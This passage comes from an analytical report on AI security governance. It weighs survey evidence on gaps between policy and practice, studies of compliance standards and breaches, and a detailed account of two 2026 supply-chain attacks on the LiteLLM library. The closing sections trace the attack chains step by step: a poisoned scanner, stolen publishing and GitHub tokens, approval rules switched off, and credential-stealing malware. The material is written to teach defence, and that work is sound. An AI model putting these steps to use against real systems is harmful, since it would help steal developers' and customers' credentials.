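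Chance could also account for much of the difference. With only 57 executives, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large.

Poor communication is another explanation. A security analyst who spends the day reading alerts may never have seen the AI risk register. Yet only 3% of practitioners said they didn't know how their organisation managed AI risk, so most believed they knew. Bromiley argues that a programme the staff can't see "is not governing much in practice". This is probably true of rules that staff have to follow themselves, but less true of safeguards built into software, because the retailer's $50 limit works whether or not the analysts have heard of it.

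Bromiley sees a further contradiction in the executives' answers, because 44% said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI governance policy, and he believes some of them also reported a formal programme. But 50% reported a formal programme, and the two groups add up to 94%, so they could be entirely different people.

The survey contains better evidence on how companies check their suppliers. Among practitioners' organisations, 69% carried out AI-specific assessments of third parties, and 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without auditing them. These figures total 116%, so at least 16% of organisations did both. Bromiley thinks this is possible only if the assessment is a form-filling exercise, the ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan described. Some of these companies may instead have audited their riskiest suppliers and trusted the others. The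 overlap has probably grown, because the previous year's figures were 57% and 27%, which don't have to overlap.

Asked for the primary driver of AI governance, 43% of practitioners named internal risk management and 24% named regulation. This fits less well with the theory that companies adopt policies mainly to satisfy outsiders, since regulation should then be a common motive. The answers may understate that motive, though. One respondent described the job as to "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore," but few people would tell a pollster that their employer wrote a policy for show.

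### Having a process and using it

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third of organisations have no such process.

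Respondents said whether their organisation had a process in place. In its summary, the World Economic Forum overstates this result by describing it as the percentage of respondents "assessing the security of AI tools". The retailer could truthfully say it had a process even if its developers had skipped the form at the last five launches. The answers about frequency are closer to describing what people do, but they are also self-reported.

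AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the 804 respondents as executives, academics, civil society figures and public-sector security leaders from 92 countries. The 27-point rise is too large to be a sampling accident, though a change in who answered could account for part of it. Many organisations have recently adopted a process. Meyer and Rowan would predict this under public pressure, but it would also happen if companies had started to take the risk seriously.

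TechInformed reports that 56% of organisations in Check Point's early 2026 survey had no formal process for testing the security of generative AI applications or tested them only when the need arose. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a company can review every AI tool it buys, perhaps by reading the supplier's audit report, and still have no routine for running test attacks on the applications it builds.

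### What cloud settings show

Orca Security can observe practice directly, because its software reads the settings in its customers' cloud accounts. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) covers the production systems of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Some faults had become less common since its 2024 report and others more common:

| Fault | 2024 | 2026 |
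|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access left on in Amazon's SageMaker, a service for building models | 98% | 76% |
| SageMaker without a newer protection against theft of a machine's credentials | 77% | 48% |
| Hugging Face keys stored insecurely | 35% | 25% |
| OpenAI keys stored insecurely | 20% | 28% |
| Anthropic keys stored insecurely | 13% | 40% |

The SageMaker rows give the share of organisations using that service, and the others give the share of each provider's users with at least one exposed key. A key is a password-like code that software uses to connect to a model. Orca also found that 57% of organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, had not configured its guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs.

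Measured figures can also be misleading. Orca's headline claim that 80% of SageMaker users run with all five insecure default settings conflicts with its own finding that only 48% lacked the newer credential protection, one of the five. Orca also reports that 99.9% of alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. If its software removes an alert once a customer installs the fix, almost all the remaining alerts will be unpatched no matter how many fixes customers install.

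Orca measured whether customers manage their own encryption keys, and between 87% and 98% did not, depending on the service. The report calls encryption "effectively absent", but these customers' data still has the cloud provider's default encryption, which leaves the provider in control of the keys. Default encryption probably also protects the AI data of many organisations in Tenable's survey that did not report encrypting it.

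These organisations pay Orca for software that points out such faults, so they may be more careful than average, and other companies could be in a worse state. More importantly, Orca did not record what its customers' policies required, so a company that left administrator access on might have a rule against it or no rule at all. To measure the gap between policy and practice, Orca would have to collect its customers' written policies and compare them with the settings it already reads.

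Orca calls the faults "compliance liabilities", citing the EU's high-risk rules, which it expected to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed those rules, so none of these settings can have broken them yet.

### Innocent explanations

A company that adopts a framework in January may not finish its first tests until November, because it may have to hire a tester first. *How Complexity and Weak AI Security Put Cloud Environments at Risk* (2025) reports that 34% of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Tenable were only trying AI out in May 2025. Many of them may have chosen a framework before they had a finished system to test, so delay could explain a good part of the survey's results.

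Delay is a weaker explanation for the results that did not improve over the following year. In the SANS survey, the share of practitioners reporting a formal programme rose from 35% to 36%, and the share reporting early-stage policies rose from 42% to 43%. These figures might understate progress, because the share of organisations actively using AI for security rose from 50% to 78% in the same period, and companies that had just started would replace those that had moved on from the early stage.

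In IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations, 35% had no AI governance policy and 33% were still developing one, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*. The total of 68% is five points higher than the year before, about as large a difference as chance could produce between two samples of this size. But ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* notes that five of the six governance controls IBM measured in both years had become less common. One was a requirement that the IT department approve AI before deployment, which fell from 45% to 38%, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. IBM studied different organisations each year, so the figures don't show that any company dropped a control, but they make it harder to argue that companies are steadily putting their policies into practice.

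Low-risk uses need fewer safeguards. A company that uses AI only to draft public product descriptions has little reason to pay for red teaming or manage its own encryption keys. This could account for many of the organisations that did no AI-specific testing in Tenable's survey, some of the missing guardrails in Orca's data, and the 24% in the World Economic Forum's survey that assess a tool only once.

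The low risk of some AI uses doesn't explain why Check Point's respondents didn't enforce policies they had written, because a policy can exempt low-risk uses. It also doesn't excuse a badly stored key. A thief can use a stolen key to run models at the owner's expense, even if the owner only used it to draft product descriptions. Orca cites a case in which the charges reached $46,000 a day. The missing audits in IBM's study are also hard to justify by low risk, since a company can't judge a tool to be low-risk before it knows that its employees are using it.

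Poor coordination may explain more of these cases than deliberate pretence. Security Management reports that only 19% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study coordinated the work of their governance and security teams. None of the surveys covered whether anyone had meant a policy to go unused, so their results can't distinguish companies that were "faking it" from those "muddling through", in Crilly and colleagues' terms. At the retailer, the compliance team could require a test before every change without anyone telling the developers.

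## Whether meeting requirements reduces breaches

Once the retailer's developers learn about the rule, they may test the agent before every change by pasting in the same 20 well-known attack phrases. That closes the policy–practice gap but leaves a means–ends gap, because the test would never reveal a refund tool that accepts any order number.

An auditor can tell from the records whether a test was skipped, but not whether it was useful, so researchers looking for requirements that are met without improving security need other methods. Some read the requirements and ask what an attacker could still do to an organisation that met them all. Others compare breaches at organisations with different security practices.

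### What critics say standards get wrong

Critics argue that standards omit important attacks and change more slowly than attackers do, and that collecting evidence of compliance takes time staff could spend on defence. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, found some support for each claim in three US standards for federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075), payment card data (PCI DSS) and the computers that run the electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6).

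Six researchers divided up the standards and read them line by line. They assumed that an organisation did only what the text required, then recorded whatever would still leave it insecure. Four experts who worked with the standards assessed a third of these issues. All four had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists, which made the assumption of literal compliance plausible.

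| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues judged | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Experts confirmed an issue if they had seen it cause security problems or had found its effects in a working system. They confirmed 36 of 49 issues, but the researchers had mainly sent them the riskiest ones, so this rate doesn't show how many of the other 99 are real. Nearly all the confirmed issues were in two of the standards. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, thought related documents covered some of the gaps.

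Several of the omissions were basic. The card standard relied on antivirus software alone to stop malicious programs. It also applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass its audit with unprotected computers next to that part. The tax rules let technicians restore a backup after a break-in without first checking whether the attacker had infected it.

Defenders of standards can reply that a standard is a minimum and that sensible organisations add to it. New York City's cyber command, whose staff judged the tax rules, had a board that reviewed every request to change a system, and it used software that raised an alert whenever a new device joined the network. These measures closed several of the gaps, but the tax rules required neither. The grid expert had audited some facilities that did more than the minimum and others that followed the text exactly.

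An organisation that does only what a standard requires remains exposed to whatever the standard omits, but without the standard it might do even less. A standard with omissions could be better, but the omissions don't show that organisations would be safer without it.

An outdated rule can do harm. The tax rules still required people to change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this encourages them to write new passwords down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues concluded that the rule forced organisations to make a worse decision than they might have made themselves. They then tried nine times over three months to report their findings to the tax agency, but received only automated replies.

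The payment card industry responded faster, adopting the recommendation to protect the whole network in the next version of its standard before it had opened that version for comments. Writers of standards can also avoid naming technologies. The US security rule for health data, for example, lets each hospital decide which measures are reasonable. Such a rule stays current longer, but a hospital can satisfy it with poor choices. Old rules can still be useful because attackers keep using old methods. A requirement for a second login factor still helps against a thief with a stolen password, even if it does nothing about prompt injection.

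The third complaint is supported by figures on how long organisations spend preparing for inspections. Preparing for one tax-data inspection occupied New York's compliance team and several technicians for about four months. Grid operators often spend a year preparing for an audit that takes place every three years. Companies that handle card payments typically assign one or two people full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection, but an assessor told the researchers that those people were making sure overdue repairs were finished in time. Those repairs improve security, even if the company should have made them months earlier, so not all of the preparation is paperwork.

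Badly designed penalties may do more damage than the paperwork. The card standard added audit checks for companies that had installed certain optional controls, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing the controls. Grid operators could be fined for weaknesses they had reported themselves, and adding a server to store security logs meant one more device where an auditor might find a fault. The grid expert wanted to end fines for self-reported weaknesses. A defender of requirements could agree with him, since this objection is to how regulators punish failures, not to having requirements.

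### An attempt to score AI standards

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies a similar method to three documents about AI: NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator; and ALTAI, an EU checklist for organisations to assess whether their AI is trustworthy. Five researchers read the documents between May 2023 and May 2024 and listed 136 security concerns, and four industry experts reviewed a selection.

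The researchers rated the probability of each concern from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then combined the two into a risk score. From these ratings they calculated several measures for each document:

| Measure | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns found | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Overall risk severity | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| "Compliance-security gap", as published | 69% | 80% | 75% |
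| The same gap, worked out from the paper's counts | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Exposure to attack | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The "compliance-security gap" is the share of the concerns researchers found in a document that they rated high or extremely high risk. The paper describes these as risks that the document leaves unaddressed, but the researchers listed only problems. A score of 80% would therefore mean that they considered four in five of those problems serious, not that the document misses 80% of the risks to an AI system. The published percentages also conflict with the paper's own counts, which put all three documents within three percentage points of each other.

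The measure of exposure to attack is also misleading, because it mostly reflects how far the concerns share a single root cause. Each concern has one of four root causes, such as an ambiguous instruction or a process that the document doesn't define fully. Squaring each root cause's share of the concerns and adding up the results reproduces all three published scores. ALTAI has the highest score because 19 of its 28 concerns come from poorly defined processes. A document would score about 0.25 whether it had one concern for each root cause or a hundred.

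The paper also reports an average "root cause vulnerability score", which is 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two. It attributes ALTAI's higher score to its reliance on broad principles. But each root cause's score is its share of the total risk, so the average depends only on the number of root causes, however much risk the researchers found. ALTAI's concerns had three root causes and the others' had four.

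The individual concerns are more useful than the scores. For instance, NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without stating how often. A company could satisfy such instructions with very little work. Other concerns have little to do with attackers. For example, the paper illustrates the dangers of vague processes with the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020, which caused outrage because people considered it unfair.

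The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's data rights, and ALTAI's purpose is to promote trustworthy AI, so neither was meant as a security standard. The researchers concede this but argue that many organisations use such documents as security guidance anyway. That is a fair warning to those organisations, but their choice of the wrong document is not a flaw in ALTAI. The researchers also finished before the UK's AI security code and the ETSI standard appeared, so their results don't apply to the documents that deal most directly with attacks on AI.

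### What the 97% figure leaves out

Reading a standard can reveal its weaknesses, but judging how much they matter requires data on breaches. The best-known figure for AI comes from IBM (2025), which reported that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls. Because this figure covers only organisations that had a breach, it does not show whether such controls would have prevented most of the breaches.

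That conclusion also requires knowing what share of organisations without an AI breach lacked the controls. Of every 100 organisations with an AI breach, 97 lacked the controls and 3 had them, so the odds of lacking them were about 32.3 to 1. If 90% of unbreached organisations also lacked them, the odds for that group would be 9 to 1. The odds ratio would then be about 3.6 (32.3 ÷ 9), meaning that the odds of an AI breach were 3.6 times as high for organisations without the controls. If 97% of unbreached organisations lacked them, the ratio would be 1, and the controls would have no association with breaches.

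| Unbreached organisations that lacked the controls | Odds ratio if 97% of breached ones did (2025) | Odds ratio if 92% did (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 97% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A ratio below 1 would mean that organisations with the controls had higher odds of a breach. This could happen even if the controls did no harm, because a company that uses AI heavily has more reason to install them and more systems for attackers to target.

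IBM can't supply the missing figure, because it studies only organisations that have had a breach. It could come closer by publishing the same percentage for organisations in its sample whose breaches did not involve AI. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* quotes IBM's statement that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". The 97% figure doesn't show this, although the claim may well be true.

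The figure is also based on few organisations. Only 13% of the 600 in the study, or about 78, had an AI breach, so two or three of those had proper controls. IBM called the breached group a small part of its sample. Respondents may also have judged their controls not "proper" because their AI system had just been breached.

The 2026 edition, described in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), has the same limitation. Joos's *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (2026) reports that 92% of the companies in it that had an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls. The small drop could mean that good controls are spreading or that the group of companies was different.

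The case for access controls doesn't depend on IBM's figure, because a tester can confirm that the refund tool rejects other customers' orders. It is harder to test whether a whole certificate or set of legal requirements is worth having.

### Evidence from hospitals

Evidence on whether meeting requirements reduces breaches has to come from general computer security. Much of it comes from US hospitals, which must by law protect patients' records and disclose breaches. Researchers also have detailed records of hospitals' security purchases. None of the studies concerns attacks on AI.

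Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared security products that healthcare organisations bought before a breach with those they bought in response to one. Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, reports that the study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years. Organisations that invested before a breach had fewer breaches afterwards, but this advantage was smaller where they were under legal pressure. Kwon and Johnson took this to mean that voluntary investment works better than required investment.

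In one version of their model, which uses the products' estimated cost, each unit of early investment was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower when there was no legal requirement. With a legal requirement, the rate was about 1% lower. The estimate of this difference is a little less than twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is borderline. The model accounts for whether a law applied, but not for why a hospital bought a product. A hospital under a legal requirement may have wanted the product anyway.

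The same model links legal requirements themselves to fewer breaches. For an organisation with no security investment, the estimated breach rate was 79% lower with a legal requirement than without one. The difference shrank as the organisation's own early investment grew. The 79% is an extrapolation to an extreme case, and states with such laws may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that requirements help most where organisations have invested little on their own.

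*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, reached a similar conclusion. It found that compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in those with mature ones. Its statistical method allowed for compliance and security each affecting the other, because a breach can make a hospital less compliant or prompt it to become more so. The study relied on hospitals' own perception of their compliance, which may be generous, but the result supports the defenders' claim that minimum requirements are most useful to organisations without much expertise.

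Buying the expected security products may not be enough to reduce breaches either. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and identified 938 breaches. It counted how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital used. Hospitals that used more of them did not have fewer breaches, and if anything had slightly more.

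One possible reason is that hospitals buy technology after a breach, but the result hardly changed when Angst and colleagues compared purchases and breaches in different years. They suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers. Better-equipped hospitals may also detect breaches that others miss.

Angst and colleagues expected the technology to work better in hospitals that adopted it "substantively", by building it into daily routines, than in those that adopted it "symbolically", to look responsible. They couldn't observe this difference, so they used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach rates changed over time. The rate rose steeply in one group and stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the other. They labelled the first group symbolic and the second substantive, because the first contained more of the hospitals they expected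 to adopt symbolically, such as older, smaller and for-profit ones. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be in the first group, but these were more likely to be in the second.

The labels may be right, but the finding that symbolic adopters suffered more breaches is partly circular, because the model used breaches to form the groups. The model also puts the steeply rising group's probability of a breach in 2013 at 38 percentage points above the other group's, yet only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If both figures are right, the steeply rising group included at most about one hospital in 18.

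The number of breaches also depends on how researchers count them. When a chain of hospitals reported a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most shared a patient index. They therefore found 515 hospitals with a breach for 2005 to 2010, while Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases.

*Where is IT in Information Security?* reports that, among 260 US-listed companies over eight years, spending on security measures alone did not reliably prevent breaches. The paper recommends combining this spending with greater awareness of threats and of the available defences.

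### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government certification scheme that requires five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the scheme's designers chose these controls to defend against someone attacking over the internet with publicly known tools. They considered many additional controls, asking whether each would make a tangible difference against that attacker and taking into account that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow. This is much like an engineering-led team's threat modelling, but done once for thousands of organisations.

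The main evidence that Cyber Essentials works comes from insurance. The UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* cites data showing that organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim, and presents this as proof. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims and specifies that the comparison is with uncertified organisations that hold the same insurance policy. CyberSmart sells certification, but it took the figure from the NCSC. The later figure implies less than half as many claims as the earlier one. For every 100 claims by uncertified organisations, an equal number of certified ones would make 8 claims rather than 20.

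Holding the policy constant makes the comparison fairer, but the two groups may still differ. According to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, which runs the scheme, certified organisations receive up to £25,000 of cover with their certificate if they are based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, have a turnover below £20 million, certify the whole organisation and opt in. Uncertified organisations presumably have to buy the policy, and those that expect to make a claim have more reason to do so. Companies that seek a certificate are also likely to be more careful already.

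Claims are an imperfect measure of incidents as well. A group of 1,000 certified firms and a group of 1,000 uncertified firms could each have 20 incidents. If the uncertified firms claimed for all 20, but the certified firms forgot about their bundled insurance and claimed for only four, the certified group would make 80% fewer claims despite having the same number of incidents. The true explanation is probably less extreme, but the published percentages don't rule this one out. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* records that the government told Parliament it held no information on payouts under the scheme's insurance, so outsiders can't easily check.

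The government also commissioned an evaluation of the scheme. CyberSmart reports that 80% of the people surveyed for it agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This is the opinion of people who know the scheme, and it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

The wealth management firm St James's Place required all the firms in its partner network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter version of the certificate. This case avoids one of the problems above, because the partners did not volunteer. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* report a fall of around 80% in security incidents, a large effect that is hard to explain by the partners having been unusually careful. But there was no comparison group, so other security measures or a change in how partners reported incidents could account for some of the fall. The NCSC also had good reason to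 choose a success story for its website.

Even if Cyber Essentials prevents four in five of the incidents it was designed for, the retailer can't expect the same result for its refund agent. An attacker can use prompt injection without breaking through a firewall or finding outdated software.

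## Certified AI suppliers that were breached

The retailer's agent needs software to pass its requests to the language model. Many developers use LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026 and again in October. The company behind LiteLLM advertised security certificates before the first attack and released a new SOC 2 report six weeks before the second.

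Breach statistics and insurance claims describe groups of companies. A detailed account of one breach can show which safeguard failed and what an auditor had checked. Four questions are useful for this:

- What had an auditor or certification body examined?
- What failed?
- Was the failed safeguard within the scope of that examination?
- Would ordinary engineering have stopped the attack?

If the certificate covered the safeguard, the breach points to a policy–practice gap if staff neglected the safeguard, or a means–ends gap if they carried it out. If the certificate didn't cover the safeguard, it gave buyers no information about it, and the breach doesn't count against the certificate.

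### The poisoned scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for known security flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on 19 March attackers changed the version labels in one of Trivy's code repositories to point to a malicious release. Developers who fetched Trivy using those labels could then receive a scanner that stole passwords and keys.

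LiteLLM ran Trivy when building its software. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses that let the attackers get from the scanner to LiteLLM's users. The build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version. It ran every step, from testing to publication, in one shared environment. It also kept long-lived publishing credentials in that environment, so the scanner, which only needed to read code, could read them too. These credentials included a token (a password-like code) for PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software.

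On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the token to publish the first of two malicious versions directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the second version also contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

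If the retailer had installed either version on the computer that runs its refund tool, the thieves could have stolen the tool's credentials for the payment provider. They could then have requested refunds directly from the provider, bypassing the $50 limit in the retailer's code.

### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. Users took 1 hour and 19 minutes to send the first report, and PyPI then took roughly the same time to block the files.

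PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and blocked the files itself. The download counts also fit PyPI's longer figure better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, and the malicious versions got more than 119,000 in total. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, that is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, which is plausible if the other installations were set to use an older version. Over 40 minutes, it would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions combined.

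LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they had a malicious version. According to PyPI's timeline, the files were blocked at about 13:11, but the longer window is a sensible precaution for a company deciding whether to replace its passwords. The number of victims can't be worked out from the number of downloads, because one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

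### What LiteLLM had certified

LiteLLM's statements about its SOC 2 reports differ, but the simplest reading is that it had both Type I and Type II reports by March 2026, since companies often get a Type I report first. In 2025, LiteLLM listed a SOC 2 Type I report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and expected a Type II report by 15 April 2025. TechInformed later found one page that described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified, and another that offered Type I, Type II and ISO 27001 reports to customers on its enterprise plan. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* page now lists only Type II.

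The type of report doesn't show whether the auditor examined the system that failed. LiteLLM offers a hosted service as well as the free library, and an audit could cover the service but not the process for publishing the library. An audit's scope can be specific. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers one named platform and the design of its security controls as of 1 August 2025.

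LiteLLM does not state the scope on its public pages, so the third question has no public answer for March, and neither gap can be confirmed. If the publishing process was in scope and LiteLLM had a written rule that every outside tool must have a fixed version, using Trivy without one would be a policy–practice gap. If the only relevant rule was to scan each release for known flaws, LiteLLM followed it and the scan itself let the attackers in, which would be an unusually clear means–ends gap.

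A smaller incident the same month illustrates the second kind of problem. On 18 March, LiteLLM reported that some of its logs could contain customers' access keys in plain text. An auditor who checked only that the company kept logs would have found the control working.

### The dispute over Delve

Delve, a start-up that sells compliance services, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work, according to a TechCrunch report that TechInformed cites. Digital Today reports that LiteLLM had hired Delve twice.

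By the end of March, Delve faced accusations unrelated to Trivy. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver alleged that the company wrote the auditors' assessments, tests and conclusions in advance and relied on audit firms that approved them without real verification. The writer also alleged that Delve told clients that US accounting firms had produced the audit reports. If the allegations are true, Delve both helped clients prepare for audits and judged the results, which would undermine the purpose of an audit.

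Delve's founder denied the allegations, and the company offered its customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests. It also offered engagement letters from auditors, which normally set out what an auditor has agreed to examine. These offers don't help decide who was right, because a company might make them whether it was confident in its work or afraid of losing customers.

LiteLLM decided to switch from Delve to Vanta, a competitor. On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek a new SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate with Vanta's help. The announcement did not mention Delve. Jaff said on social media that LiteLLM would choose an independent auditor itself. LiteLLM published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* on 8 September.

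The LiteLLM breach is weak evidence that anyone faked an audit, because an honest auditor could have checked which employees had access to LiteLLM's systems, found everything in order, and never asked what a scanner could read. A faked audit also wouldn't show that LiteLLM's safeguards were bad, since a company can do careful work and receive a worthless report on it. The strongest link between the breach and a faked audit would be a report stating that an auditor had tested the protection of LiteLLM's publishing credentials and found it effective when it wasn't.

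### Whether ordinary engineering would have stopped the March attack

Each of the three weaknesses has a familiar remedy. LiteLLM could have pinned Trivy to a specific version, run the scanner where it couldn't reach the publishing credentials, and replaced those credentials with ones that expire quickly. Either of the first two would probably have stopped the attack. The third would only have made the stolen credentials harder to exploit, because malware that runs during a release can use a short-lived credential immediately.

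Pinning only the version label might not have been enough, because the attackers had moved Trivy's labels to different code. PyPI recommends pinning a hash, which is a fingerprint of the exact code, instead.

LiteLLM adopted many of these remedies within days. It replaced the affected keys, deleted about 6,000 open branches (parallel copies of its code), and began to separate testing, scanning and publication. It hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and the security firm Veria Labs to examine its software. It also set up a working group to build threat models. On 30 March, it released a clean version through a new build system.

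Outside testers soon found other problems, including a way to bypass the login on systems with one optional setting switched on. Someone also used LiteLLM's new bug bounty programme to report an SQL injection weakness, an old and preventable type of flaw, in the code the certified company had shipped to check customers' keys.

### A key that nobody cancelled

By autumn, LiteLLM had a redesigned release process, outside testers and a new audit, but the October attack bypassed most of these measures. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account.

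On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for AI agents that propose changes to code. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file from public view and noted that the exposed keys needed to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was published.

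The agents needed an account to submit their changes. LiteLLM had given the platform an access token belonging to the owner of its entire account on GitHub, where it stores its code, instead of creating an account with limited permissions. The attacker copied the token and gained control over every repository. The attacker then used that control to run programs that collected more credentials, including those of two engineers who could approve changes.

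The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release also normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had the credentials of two.

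At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, the malicious version reached PyPI and LiteLLM's container registries, which distribute ready-to-run copies of the software. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI copy was frozen by 13:23. The containers stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Wiz said this matched a kind of crime in which thieves run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to the group linked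 to the March attack, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

### What the new audit could have found

The uncancelled key is a small, clear gap between policy and practice. LiteLLM had decided to cancel the key, but it remained active. Simple oversight would be enough to explain this, since a busy team can easily finish most of a list and forget one item.

LiteLLM's new SOC 2 report probably covered part of the time when the exposed key still worked. If the audit period lasted at least the usual three months and began after the company announced its plans on 30 March, it ran until at least the end of June, a month after the key became public. An auditor could still have missed that the key worked, because the incident records may have shown that staff spotted the mistake, removed the file and listed the keys, which looks like a competent response. The surest check would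 have been to try the old key.

The Agent Platform may also have been outside the audit's scope, which is understandable for an experiment that customers don't use. But it held a token with write access to everything in the company's GitHub account, including the release system. An audit limited to a company's product can leave out a less important system that has full access to that product. A buyer reading the report should therefore ask which systems and accounts outside its scope can change those inside it.

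Ordinary engineering would also have broken this chain. Cancelling the key would have been enough. Applying least privilege, by giving the agents an account that could only propose changes, would probably have been enough too. Engineers who wanted agents to start proposing changes quickly may have found it easiest to use the owner's token.

LiteLLM had openly relaxed its rule requiring approval with a physical device, so dropping the device was a bad decision rather than a gap between policy and practice. Keeping it might not have stopped the attacker. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the requirement, though that would have left more obvious traces.

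### Which safeguards helped

| Safeguard | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor at login | Attackers used a publishing token instead of logging in | Attacker used a token issued after the owner had logged in |
| Restricted approvals | Attackers published directly to PyPI | Blocked one change until the attacker switched them off |
| Signed releases | LiteLLM began signing its container images afterwards | LiteLLM's own system signed the malicious version |
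| Users keeping an older version | Protected them | Protected them |

PyPI has required publishers to use a second login factor since the start of 2024, but this did not stop these attackers, because they stole tokens that software uses after login. LiteLLM introduced the signatures so that users could confirm that a release came from the company, but LiteLLM acknowledged that its own system had built, signed and published the malicious October version. Both safeguards leave a means–ends gap against these attacks, though they have some use against others.

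Of the rules in place, the approval restrictions on the release system came closest to limiting the harm. They blocked the attacker's quieter plan and forced the attacker to change the repository's settings, which was easier to notice. But LiteLLM became aware of the attack only after the malicious version was public. An immediate alert to staff whenever the restrictions were switched off would have made the extra visibility much more useful. The restrictions were LiteLLM's own, and its account does not link them to a certificate.

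Pinning software to specific versions protected more people. In March, customers who used LiteLLM's official container were safe because the company had pinned the versions of the components inside it. In October, attackers poisoned the official containers too, but anyone who stayed on an earlier version was safe, as were enterprise customers on a separate private release.

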